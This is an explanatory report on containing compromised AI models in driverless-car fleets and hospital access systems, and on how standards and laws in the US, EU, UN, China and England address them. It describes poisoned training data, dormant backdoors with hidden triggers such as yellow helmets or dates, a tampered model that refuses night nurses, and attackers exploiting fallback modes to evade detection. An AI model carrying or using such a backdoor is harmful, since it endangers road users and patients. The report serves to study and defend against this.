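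A tampered access model could overwhelm the review. If it refused an extra 1% of 100,000 daily requests and staff used break-glass each time, reviewers would have 1,000 more cases a day, or about 33 hours of work. An employee's snooping could go unnoticed among them. But a tenfold jump in emergency access is easy to notice, so a hospital should monitor the daily count for signs of a compromised model, as well as checking the people who used break-glass.

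Logging can also deter staff from reading information they need. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian health workers in which 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the system would record it. A hospital that punishes honest use of break-glass could make this worse.

The emergency option also has to bypass whatever has failed. If a face matcher rejects a doctor, the system cannot identify her and may never show her the option. A ward can prepare by keeping the passwords to a few emergency accounts in sealed envelopes. Several people could use the same account, so the ward would need a paper record of who opened each envelope.

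### Returning to fixed rules

Break-glass access helps one clinician at a time, so if the model is suspect, the hospital can switch a ward back to fixed rules based on role and department. The hospital has to keep those rules up to date while the model is in use, which gives up part of the saving that made the model attractive.

The switch could be automatic. Suppose a ward makes 200 access requests an hour and a healthy model refuses 1% of them, or two an hour. The hospital switches to fixed rules whenever there are ten refusals in an hour. If refusals are independent, a healthy model would trigger the switch by chance about once every two and a half years on that ward. A tampered model that refused an extra 10% of requests would almost always trigger it within the first hour. One that refused an extra 1% would take about five days on average to trigger it.

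An attacker with a stolen password might deliberately trigger the switch to fixed rules, for example by making many requests that the model is sure to refuse, so that the model can no longer flag the login as suspicious. The hospital can limit what the attacker gains by relaxing only the access that patients depend on. Under the fixed rules, staff could still open records and take urgent drugs, but they would need a second employee's approval to export thousands of records or change another person's permissions.

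### Doors that unlock and doors that stay locked

Electric locks fall back to a set state when they lose power. A fail-safe lock unlocks, and a fail-secure lock stays locked. A magnetic lock is fail-safe because its magnet holds the door only while current flows.

Many hospital rooms can be secured without trapping the people inside. During a power cut, a pharmacy door can stay locked from the corridor to keep out thieves while a mechanical handle on the inside lets people escape a fire. The drawback is that staff outside need a key to reach the drugs.

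Fire safety and security conflict at doors that keep people in, such as those in a secure psychiatric ward or a maternity unit guarding against abduction. A handle that anyone can use would defeat the purpose of these doors. If they unlock with the fire alarm, people can escape, but anyone who sets off the alarm can also open them. If they stay locked until staff arrive with keys, a false alarm won't open them, but patients in a fire depend on staff arriving quickly. A hospital can lower the risk by posting staff at the doors when the alarm sounds, provided it has enough people on the night shift.

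Neither kind of lock helps with a compromised model, because the power stays on and the lock correctly carries out a wrong decision. A fail-safe door could stay shut in front of a resuscitation team if the model denies them access. Staff therefore need a key or an emergency switch that works without the access software, and the fire alarm should cut power to the lock directly, without going through that software. These recommendations are based on how the locks work rather than on records of attacks.

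### Releasing a new model to a few cars first

In a staged release, a company sends a new model to a small part of the fleet, watches for problems and then extends the release to more vehicles. In a fleet of 3,000, a 1% first stage exposes 30 vehicles. If the model fails badly in those, the other 2,970 do not receive it.

The first stage catches only failures that are common enough to appear in it. If each car has a chance p of a visible failure per day, the chance that n cars reveal the problem in a week is

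1 − (1 − p)⁷ⁿ.

Waymo's school-bus defect gives a rough, realistic value for p. If the 19 illegal passes counted in Texas were the only ones over the eleven weeks, the 3,067 affected vehicles made about one illegal pass per 12,000 car-days. Other passes may have gone uncounted, which would make the defect easier to detect than the second row of this table suggests.

| How often the model fails | 30 cars for a week | 300 cars for a week | 3,000 cars for a week |
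|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 car-days | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 12,000 car-days | 2% | 16% | 83% |
| Only with a trigger that nobody presents | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a dormant backdoor. The attacker can keep a trigger such as an unusual helmet out of sight until every car has the model, or choose a trigger date after the final stage. Adding cars or weeks helps expose the backdoor only if the trigger happens to appear. Engineers can search for a date trigger by running the whole system in simulation with the clock set forward, but they cannot test every possible object.

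A company could limit the damage from a dormant backdoor by not using the same model in every car. If half the fleet used a separately trained model, a trigger would affect 1,500 cars instead of 3,000. The company would have to test and maintain both models, and using two would not protect the fleet if both were trained on the same poisoned data.

Hospitals can release models in stages too, starting with one ward. They can also run a new access model beside the old rules and compare the decisions before the model controls anything. This is safer than a first stage on the road because the new model cannot refuse anyone access during the trial, but it would also miss a backdoor that stays dormant during the trial.

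### Rolling back

Rollback, which means returning to an earlier model, is the quickest fix if the latest release is at fault and the earlier copy is clean. If the poisoned data entered training three releases ago, going back one release does not help, so the company needs to keep several old versions and a record of the data used to train each.

Reverting to an older model brings back faults that were fixed after it was released. A robotaxi company that went back to a version from before its construction-zone fix would face that hazard again, and might have to keep its cars off freeways. Update systems also often block older versions to stop attackers from reinstalling one with a known security hole, so the company may have to sign the old model again as a new release.

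The speed of a rollback also matters. One that took 13 days, as Waymo's June remedy did, would be adequate for a rare fault, but if the model were causing crashes, the company would have to take the cars off the road first. Hospital staff could return to the old rules within minutes if the server already held a working copy that the intruder had not altered.

Most failures in this table's last column happen because the measure shares something with the model it is meant to contain.

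| Measure | What it can contain | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate system for the last manoeuvre | A faulty driving model or a lost network | Extra sensors and computing | It uses the main model's object list, or there is no room to stop |
| Independent collision check | Missed obstacles, including those hidden by a backdoor | Needless braking | One release changes both the check and the model |
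| Limits on remote commands | A stolen staff login | Slower recovery of stuck cars | The attacker replaces the software that enforces the limits |
| Sorting requests for help | A flood of requests | Less urgent cars wait longer | The model reports the wrong urgency |
| Break-glass access | Wrongful denials | Lost privacy and reviewers' time | The system cannot identify the clinician, or nobody reviews the log |
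| Return to fixed rules | A tampered access model | Keeping two systems up to date | An intruder triggers the switch to escape the model |
| Manual door release | A door that wrongly stays shut | Keys to guard, and some loss of security | The release depends on the access software |
| Staged release | Faults that appear often | Slower safety fixes | A backdoor stays dormant |
| Rollback | A bad recent release | The return of old faults | The earlier copy is also poisoned |

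## How do vehicle safety and security rules deal with a compromised model?

Independent collision checks, staged releases and clean copies of old models cost money, so whether a company has them depends partly on what standards and laws require. Technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are mostly voluntary, though a car maker may require its suppliers to follow them. Laws are binding, and following a standard is often the easiest way to comply with them.

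An invented case in which nobody breaks into a computer helps to compare these rules. A robotaxi company buys labelled road images from an outside firm. Someone at that firm edits yellow helmets onto some of the cyclists and leaves those riders unlabelled, so the company's perception model learns to ignore cyclists in yellow helmets. The model passes the company's tests, which include few such helmets. The company signs the model and sends it to all 3,000 of its cars, which accept it because the signature is valid.

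### Five standards

| Standard | What it covers | Main evidence | Effect on the poisoned update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electronics and software | Hazard analysis, design reviews, fault tests | Could limit the harm through an independent backup |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate performance without a fault | Tests in familiar and unfamiliar situations | Might detect it by luck |
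| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on a vehicle's electronics and software | Threat analysis, security tests | Protects delivery, but probably not the training data |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | Requirements and checks for data and models | Best chance of prevention |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle | A structured argument and an independent assessment | Depends on whether anyone considered poisoning |

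Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could avoid the harm. A driverless car that fails to detect a cyclist gets the worst rating on all three, which is the only combination that leads to ASIL D, the strictest safety level. For random hardware failures, ASIL D sets a target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Nobody can calculate such a rate for a poisoned model, because the failure depends on an attacker's decision and not on parts wearing out.

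ISO 26262's rules on backups are more useful. If two systems protect against the same hazard, engineers have to show that a single cause will not disable both. This analysis should reveal a collision check that gets its list of objects from the model it is meant to check. The weakness is the same whether a bug or an attacker corrupts the list, so following ISO 26262 can also limit the harm from an attack, even though the standard was not written to cover attacks.

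ISO 21448 applies to a car that works as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as one whose camera cannot cope with low sun. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that lead to unsafe behaviour. A yellow helmet that an attacker has chosen as a trigger has the same effect. But the standard excludes security threats, so it does not require engineers to look for a condition that an attacker has deliberately kept rare.

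The release test might still reveal the backdoor by chance. Suppose the test has 20,000 scenes with a cyclist, and a clean model misses 20 of them. If one rider in 10,000 wears a yellow helmet, about two scenes will include one, and the poisoned model will miss about 22 cyclists in total. The normal variation in such a count is about 4.5 (the square root of 20), so 22 misses would look normal. It is worth examining each missed cyclist individually, because an engineer who did so might notice the two helmets.

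Security engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 list what an attacker might want to reach, then rate how bad and how feasible each attack would be. The standard formally covers only the vehicle and its components, though engineers may also consider outside systems, such as a company's servers. A team could therefore do everything the standard requires, conclude that the update channel needs signatures and well-guarded keys, and never examine the firm that supplies the images.

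ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the closest fit. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. A company that follows it sets safety requirements for its datasets and checks that the data meet them. One obvious check is to have a second firm relabel a random sample. If 2.5% of the images were poisoned, the lower of the two shares in the earlier yellow-helmet experiment, the chance that a sample of only 100 images contains at least one is

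1 − (1 − 0.025)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

A single unlabelled rider would look like carelessness, but a sample of 1,000 images would contain about 25, all in yellow helmets, and that pattern is much harder to dismiss.

Relabelling is cheap and would probably stop the attack in the test case. It would not stop the attack in the yellow-helmet experiment itself, because Shuai and colleagues altered the clips, not the labels. The specification also mainly covers honest mistakes, such as gaps in the data, and lets the company choose its own checks.

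UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the whole safety case, in which the company makes claims, such as "the car detects cyclists reliably", and supports each one with arguments and evidence. An assessor independent of the development team looks for gaps. The standard sets no pass mark for driving, but it requires the company to keep measuring whether its claims hold on the road, which could detect the poisoned model after its first failures. Before then, detection depends on whether the company or the assessor has asked how the evidence would look if the training data were corrupt.

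### Between safety and security

The test case concerns both security staff, because its cause is an attack, and safety staff, because its only symptom is a car that fails to detect a cyclist. Safety engineers may assume that the security team has dealt with attackers, while the security team finds no stolen password, altered file or invalid signature. Both ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 require safety and security staff to communicate, but the people who buy and prepare training data may belong to neither group.

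The division could do the most damage after the first crash. Safety engineers would probably treat the missed cyclist as ordinary poor performance, collect more images of similar riders and retrain the model. If they sent those images to the same firm for labelling, the attacker could poison the new training data too. Someone therefore needs to check for tampering whenever a model fails in an oddly specific way, but none of the five standards clearly assigns that job.

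### What the law requires before an update

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity | In force | Approval authorities and their technical services |
| UN Regulation 156, on software updates | In force | Approval authorities and their technical services |
| UN Regulation 185, on automated driving | Not yet in force | Approval authorities |
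| UN global technical regulation on automated driving | Adopted in June, but has no effect until a country puts it into its own law | Depends on the country |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | In force, amended in March | Approval authorities and their technical services |
| US federal rule on the safety of automated driving | None | The manufacturer |
| California's new rules for autonomous vehicles | Adopted in April, with some parts phased in | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
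| US rule on Chinese and Russian connected-vehicle technology | In force, with its software ban starting in model year 2027 | The Commerce Department |

UN Regulation 155 applies in the EU, Japan and other places where an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, and the certificate is valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must also assess the risks to each vehicle type, including risks from suppliers, test its protections, and report to the authority at least once a year.

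An annex to the regulation lists threats and countermeasures. One threat closely resembles the test case, in that someone corrupts the software before an update while the update process stays intact. But the listed countermeasure is a secure update procedure, which the company in the test case already has. The original 2020 list has no separate entry for training data.

Authorities also review one another's work. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes guidance under which an authority shares its cybersecurity information at least 14 days before granting a first approval, so that others can comment on it. This review could reveal that an authority's methods are lax, but it would not detect a backdoor because the reviewers see documents and do not test the model.

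UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect updates from manipulation before delivery, check that the software works properly and record which version each vehicle has. If an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. These rules don't prevent the test case, because the poisoned update installs correctly. The version records would help to limit the harm later, because the company could use them to find the cars with the bad model.

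### The new UN rules on automated driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The binding version, Regulation 185, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

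The main evidence will be a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, protections for cybersecurity and software updates, and results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After approval, it must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events.

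Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the drafts rely more on these processes than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, also notes that the global version sets no single performance measure.

In the test case, the authority would receive a safety case full of genuine test results that all look good. Authorities audit whether the manufacturer has covered "reasonably foreseeable" conditions, and this requirement could help decide whether the authority asks further questions. After several published experiments, a company can hardly call poisoned training data unforeseeable, but nobody could foresee the particular helmet that acts as the trigger here. An authority might therefore reasonably demand checks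 on the data, though not a test for every possible trigger.

The comparison with a careful human driver also suits a fleet poorly, because human drivers do not all make the same mistake on the same day. A fleet could be safer than human drivers on average and still risk thousands of failures on one day, as in the earlier example. A safety case that reports only the average would omit that risk.

Regulators are still working out how the rules fit together. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert group met in April to examine the cybersecurity and software requirements in the new automated driving rules and consider proposals on remote operation. AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security products, describes the new rules in *The UN GTR for ADS* as consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. If so, the new rules have the same gap over training data, unless an authority uses the safety case to close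 it.

### The European Union

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022). In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) added requirements for automated valet parking. Under the amended text, approval authorities or their technical services assess the driving system, so someone outside the company examines the evidence (European Commission, 2026).

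The EU's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk AI systems to guard against data poisoning and tampered pre-trained models, where appropriate. This is the clearest legal duty to protect training data, but it does not apply directly to vehicles that need type approval, including the cars in the test case. For those vehicles, the Act only obliges the Commission to take the requirement into account when writing future rules.

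### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, can act after it finds a safety defect. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. A robotaxi company that operates only in the United States could send out the poisoned update without showing any federal official its safety evidence.

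The global version of the UN rules might change this, but slowly. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for views on the draft and its possible conflicts with American standards. Countries that signed the underlying agreement are expected to start work on adopting the rules, but a country that decides it cannot adopt them need only notify the forum in writing and explain why.

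California has stricter requirements, set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must prepare a safety case and complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before it can offer a commercial service with cars. At the roughly 140 miles a day that a Waymo car averages, 50,000 miles is about 350 days of driving by one car. A fault as rare as Waymo's school-bus defect, with about one known failure per 12,000 car-days, would have only a 3% chance of appearing in that time, and a backdoor would have almost no chance.

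The DMV does not see all the evidence behind a safety case either. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies submit a description of how their evidence supports the case, because the full evidence may be too technical and bulky. The description must cover AI safety, so officials can use it to ask about poisoned data. It must also list the standards and methods the company used, but the DMV does not require any particular one because, it says, no single standard covers the whole subject.

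Companies must then report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These measures work well for a stoppage like the one in San Francisco but poorly for the test case. A car that ignores a cyclist does not brake, stop or detect a fault, so the first report might be of a collision.

The new rules would do more for the emergency services. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, whereas one call during the San Francisco blackout took 53 minutes. Local officials can also declare an emergency area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, although a compromised model could still prevent a car from leaving.

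### Chinese and Russian technology

The US Commerce Department addresses the problem by restricting suppliers based on nationality. Its January 2025 rule bans the sale of connected passenger vehicles containing certain technology from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The ban starts with model year 2027, which is now reaching showrooms, for automated driving software and the software that connects a car to outside networks. It generally starts with model year 2030 for the connection hardware. Manufacturers and importers must declare that they comply.

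The rule is best understood as a limit on who may supply the code, and it does not address whether the resulting model drives safely. It reduces the risk that a hostile government could force a supplier to send out a malicious update, which no test of the current software can rule out. It would do little about the test case, because an American labelling firm with one bribed employee would satisfy it, and even a Chinese firm might fall outside it, since labelled images are not software.

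### Repeated entries into construction zones

The recent Waymo recalls show how American regulators respond once a fault becomes visible. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones on six trips, according to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA. After further incidents in the Bay Area on 18 May, the company's safety board decided on 8 June to conduct a recall.

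NHTSA did not check the repair before Waymo installed it. The agency's letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), described the repair as still under development, although Waymo had begun updating its cars the day before. The letter required eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones, which document the recall but do not prove that the new software works.

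Waymo's recall report attributes the failures to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It describes no check for tampering. There was no particular reason to suspect tampering, but a company could file nearly the same report about the test case, correct the faulty behaviour and leave the attacker with access to its training data.

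The June repair did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department cited the failure of earlier restrictions and corrections.

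The California DMV called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway service in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, and kept operating normally on surface streets.

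This was a proportionate response that removed the cars from the place where they were failing without waiting to find the cause. The same power would therefore be useful against a compromised model, but less so when the failure isn't tied to a location. If a model fails around cyclists in yellow helmets, it could fail on any street, and the only equally safe restriction would be to stop the whole service.

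Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order stays in place until Waymo proves its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not published a numerical threshold for that proof. If it wanted 95% confidence that cars wrongly enter fewer than one construction zone in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without an error. Waymo can collect some of these on freeways, because it is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

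### China's permit freeze and draft standard

China responded to the Wuhan stoppage by stopping all robotaxi companies from expanding. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis in April and told local governments to carry out their own safety reviews. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or enter another city. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running.

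By July China was issuing permits again in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. A freeze limits how many cars the next failure can affect, but it does not repair those already on the road. This one also affected companies whose cars had not failed, which makes sense if regulators suspect that the whole industry depends too heavily on remote servers, but less sense if the fault was specific to Baidu.

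A draft mandatory standard addresses that dependence. 凤凰网科技 reports that the drafters completed it on 16 June. If communications become unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must bring the situation under reasonable control, and the company cannot leave the problem to remote staff. China's representative said in January that the country's rules build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

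The requirement would be a strong defence against an attacker who cuts the network to stop a fleet. It would not help in the test case, where the onboard model is compromised, unless the car had a separate system for the last manoeuvre.

### Flexible assurance or prescribed tests?

Most of these rules let the company decide how to show that its cars are safe. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) praises the UN rules for being technology-neutral and focused on outcomes. CLEPA represents European parts suppliers and helped to write the rules, so it has an interest in their success, but good arguments support its view. Driving systems differ too much for one set of tests. For example, a test designed for separate detection and planning models may make no sense for a single end-to-end model. Lists of attacks also go out of date, as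 the one in Regulation 155 has.

Prescribed tests are weak against backdoors because an attacker can choose a trigger the tests don't cover. If a regulation required every model to detect cyclists in yellow helmets, an attacker would use a different trigger. Volkswagen also cheated a prescribed test. Software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and kept emissions low during it, but let the cars pollute far more on the road. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions in ordinary driving.

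The same story also supports independent testing, because outsiders found what the official process had missed. A company that writes its own safety case chooses which dangers to consider and may not think of poisoned data. It also has a commercial reason to be satisfied with its answers. Waymo concluded from its own reviews in June that its cars were ready to return to freeways, and by November they were driving into construction zones again. Nothing here suggests bad faith, but engineers who have just repaired a system are badly placed to judge whether the repair is complete.

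A regulator could specify the attack used to test a company's checks and let the company choose its own defences. For example, an independent team could plant 20 backdoors in copies of the company's training data, keep the triggers secret, and count how many the company's normal checks catch. Catching all 20 would show with 95% confidence only that the checks catch at least 86% of similar backdoors. But that would still be far better evidence than a written description of the checks, and a score of five out of 20 would be hard to dismiss.

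The new UN rules leave room for such exercises. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology. To carry out the exercises, auditors would need access to training data and models that companies regard as trade secrets, and few people have the necessary skills.

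Delay is the harder problem, because if every release had to wait two weeks for an audit, cars with a known fault would have to stay on the road during that time or stop operating. Regulators could let urgent safety fixes go out first and audit them afterwards, but attackers would then have good reason to hide the poison in an urgent fix.

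## How do hospital safety and security rules deal with a compromised access model?

A hospital's access model may not be part of any regulated product, and the rules that apply to it can depend on what it unlocks. A driverless car, by contrast, is a regulated product, so some authority can ask about the model inside it.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a model from a supplier of login systems and lets it decide who may open patient records and drug cabinets. An intruder alters the model's parameters so that, between 10 pm and 6 am, it refuses one in ten requests from nurses working away from their usual ward. No outsider gets into the records or cabinets, and nobody copies any data. Day staff notice nothing, and the night nurses assume the login system is unreliable.

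### Is the access model a medical device?

In the United States, medical device makers must control their design process, investigate complaints and report dangerous malfunctions to the FDA. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. A model that checks whether a nurse may log in has no such purpose.

In 2016, Congress also excluded software for the "administrative support of a health care facility" from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) quotes the law's examples, which include billing, appointment schedules and inventory management. The list does not include access control, but it is not exhaustive. According to FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online questionnaire for software makers, a product that gives administrative support is probably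 not a device. Patient-record software is also excluded if it is certified and does roughly the job of a paper chart.

The FDA can bring excluded software back under its authority by finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But makers of products that are not devices have no duty to report injuries to the FDA, so the exclusion makes it harder to collect the evidence for such a finding.

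In the warning letter *Becton, Dickinson, and Company/CareFusion 303, Inc* (2024), the FDA treats BD's Pyxis drug cabinets as medical devices. BD had not assessed whether it needed to report eight complaints about a server, including reports of servers going offline at three hospitals, because it considered the server neither a device nor part of the Pyxis system. The FDA listed this failure among the company's violations, so a cabinet maker cannot count on avoiding medical device rules by moving access decisions to a separate server.

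In the test case, however, the model comes from a different company. The FDA could expect the cabinet maker to plan for wrongful refusals, but it has no obvious authority over the login supplier. When the model denies a nurse's login at a workstation, medical device law probably does not apply.

### What HIPAA requires

American hospitals must also follow the Security Rule under HIPAA, a federal health privacy law, which protects electronic health information. eCFR's *Technical safeguards* requires a hospital to let in only people and programs with access rights, record and examine activity in its systems, and check that users are who they claim to be. The tampered model doesn't obviously break any of these requirements, because everyone it admits has a right to be there.

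The hospital must also have a procedure for obtaining necessary health information in an emergency. This is usually break-glass access, which would help the night nurses open a record if it bypasses the model. The requirement covers only information, so it does not help a nurse who needs a drug.

The rule's administrative part, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative safeguards* (2021), fits the case better. A hospital must analyse risks to the availability of health information as well as its confidentiality. Its policies must "ensure that all members of its workforce have appropriate access", which this hospital's night nurses do not have. For buildings, the rule requires the hospital to limit physical access to its information systems while making sure that authorised people can get in, although this applies more clearly to computer rooms than to pharmacies.

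Other parts leave room for doubt:

- The hospital needs a contingency plan for events that damage systems containing health information. A model that refuses one request in ten may not have "damaged" anything.
- The integrity requirement protects health information from improper alteration, and a model's parameters are not normally health information.
- Testing the contingency plan is "addressable". A hospital can decide that it is not reasonable and appropriate, document why, and use an equivalent measure if one is reasonable.

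The required log reviews could expose the tampering, but only if someone looks at refusals. Suppose the hospital handles 100,000 requests a day and normally refuses 1% of them. If 10,000 requests come at night, and 2,000 of those are from nurses away from their usual ward, the intruder adds about 200 refusals. The daily total rises from 1,000 to 1,200, which might look like normal variation, but the night total triples from 100 to 300. HIPAA does not specifically require anyone to count refusals by time of day, and privacy staff mostly search the log for access that was granted.

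### The stalled HIPAA proposal

The US Department of Health and Human Services proposed much more detailed requirements in its *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) summarises them. Hospitals would have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of their networks, scan for vulnerabilities every six months, and hire or assign people to run a penetration test at least once a year. Contractors would have to confirm in writing every year that they have certain protections. The proposal would remove the "addressable" category, so hospitals would have to test their contingency plans.

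An inventory would at least put the access model and its supplier on a list that someone has to review. The annual penetration test would probably help less. If an intruder tampered with the model on a random day, the next test would be six months away on average, and testers usually try to get in, so they could miss a model that wrongly locks staff out. The proposal would also require plans to restore certain systems within 72 hours, which is reasonable after a ransomware attack but far too slow for a nurse who needs a drug from a locked cabinet.

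The proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule are not in force. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that HHS received nearly 5,000 comments. In July 2026, the projected date for final action moved from May 2026 to July 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) says the proposal moved from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Davis Wright Tremaine still expects HHS to finalise at least part of it. Until then, hospitals follow the existing rule, which HHS last amended in 2013.

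### The FDA's rules for drug cabinets

Since 2023, section 524B of American medical device law has required makers of connected devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, and to list their software components. FDA (2026) recommends in detail what evidence makers should submit. Its February revision made only minor changes, mainly to match new quality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026).

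These requirements may not apply to the cabinets. *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance*, from the security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, explains that section 524B covers connected devices in certain types of application for FDA review. The FDA files many Pyxis products under "cabinet, table and tray, anesthesia". Innolitics' *BRY · Cabinet, Table And Tray, Anesthesia* shows that this category is in the lowest risk class and exempt from the usual review before sale. Its official description mentions protection against static electricity but not networks or software. The exemption has limits, so a maker that built an access model into its cabinets would have to check whether they still qualified.

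An exempt product still has to meet other device rules, and FDA applied several of them to problems like the test case in its warning letter to BD. FDA found that BD's hazard analysis for one cabinet system had not considered severe risks such as a patient's death possibly caused by delayed access to drugs. BD had about 92,000 complaints of delays from freezing, shutdowns or malfunctions, and there was no evidence that it had investigated them. It also lacked a process for judging how easily someone could exploit a security flaw and how badly that could hurt a patient. In one complaint, a cabinet opened the wrong doors after a hospital reinstalled its stations following a cyberattack.

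Makers have 30 days to report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again. BD took 350 days to report one case of missing patient data, although an earlier report had linked the same malfunction to a death. The rule's wording covers wrongful denials well, but reporting depends on the maker recognising them. In the test case, the cabinet would correctly carry out a refusal from another company's model, and the nurses would probably complain to the hospital's IT desk rather than to the cabinet's maker.

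Device regulation deals with both unauthorised and delayed access through recalls. CISA's *BD Pyxis (Update A)* (2019), a US government security advisory, warned that a previously authenticated user's credentials could open Pyxis systems when they should not have worked. BD assessed the clinical risk as drug theft. RegDataLab's *Z-1119-2025 Class II Ongoing* (2025) describes a recall of 137,741 units whose software faults could delay access or allow unauthorised access.

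A fix for one error can also increase the risk of the other. In 2024 some cabinets locked users out of the dispensing software after a patch, a fault that FDA attributed to poor control of software changes. A similar problem led to the May 2025 recall mentioned earlier. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis Products* (2025), BD temporarily stopped the affected cabinets from installing patches automatically, including security patches. That kept the drawers available to nurses but left known security flaws unpatched for longer.

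### The European Union

The hospital's model is probably not a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, so the Act's requirements for such systems probably don't apply to it, though they would suit the test case. They require a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, withstand faults and resist attempts by outsiders to change its outputs.

Under the EU AI Act, AI can be high-risk because it is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or because the Act lists its use. The access model has no medical purpose, which both EU and American law require of a medical device. The Act's list includes emergency patient triage and the running of power and water supplies, but not hospital access control.

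The Act's rules for face recognition depend on how the system uses it. The list of high-risk uses does not include a workstation that checks whether a nurse is the person she claims to be. It might include a corridor camera that compares everyone who walks past with a database of staff, though the Act's preamble says that biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity or data protection should not count as high-risk. The list does include AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, so a model that searches the audit log for snooping could qualify, and might then face stricter rules than the model that can lock nurses out.

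The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers most medium-sized and large healthcare providers, whether or not they use AI. They must manage risks to their systems from all hazards, with measures for access control, suppliers and keeping services running. These duties cover the tampered model. But the directive requires only "appropriate and proportionate" measures, so a hospital could comply without testing what happens when the model wrongly refuses people entry. EU countries had to put NIS2 into national law by October 2024, and many were late.

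The supplier has duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products and subjects access control products to closer checks. Suppliers must protect programs and settings from manipulation and keep essential functions available. They have had to report severe security incidents since September 2026, but most other duties start in December 2027. The Act may not cover a model that runs purely as an online service.

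### England's clinical safety standards

The UK is outside these EU laws and has no equivalent of the AI Act. NHS trusts have cybersecurity duties under 2018 regulations, and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced in November 2025 was designed to extend such duties to large IT service providers.

England also has two mandatory standards for managing the risks that health IT poses to patients. DCB0129 applies to the maker of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Each must keep a hazard log, write a safety case and have a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversee the work. In the log, staff describe how the system could contribute to a patient's injury, rate the severity and likelihood, and record what they have done to reduce the risk.

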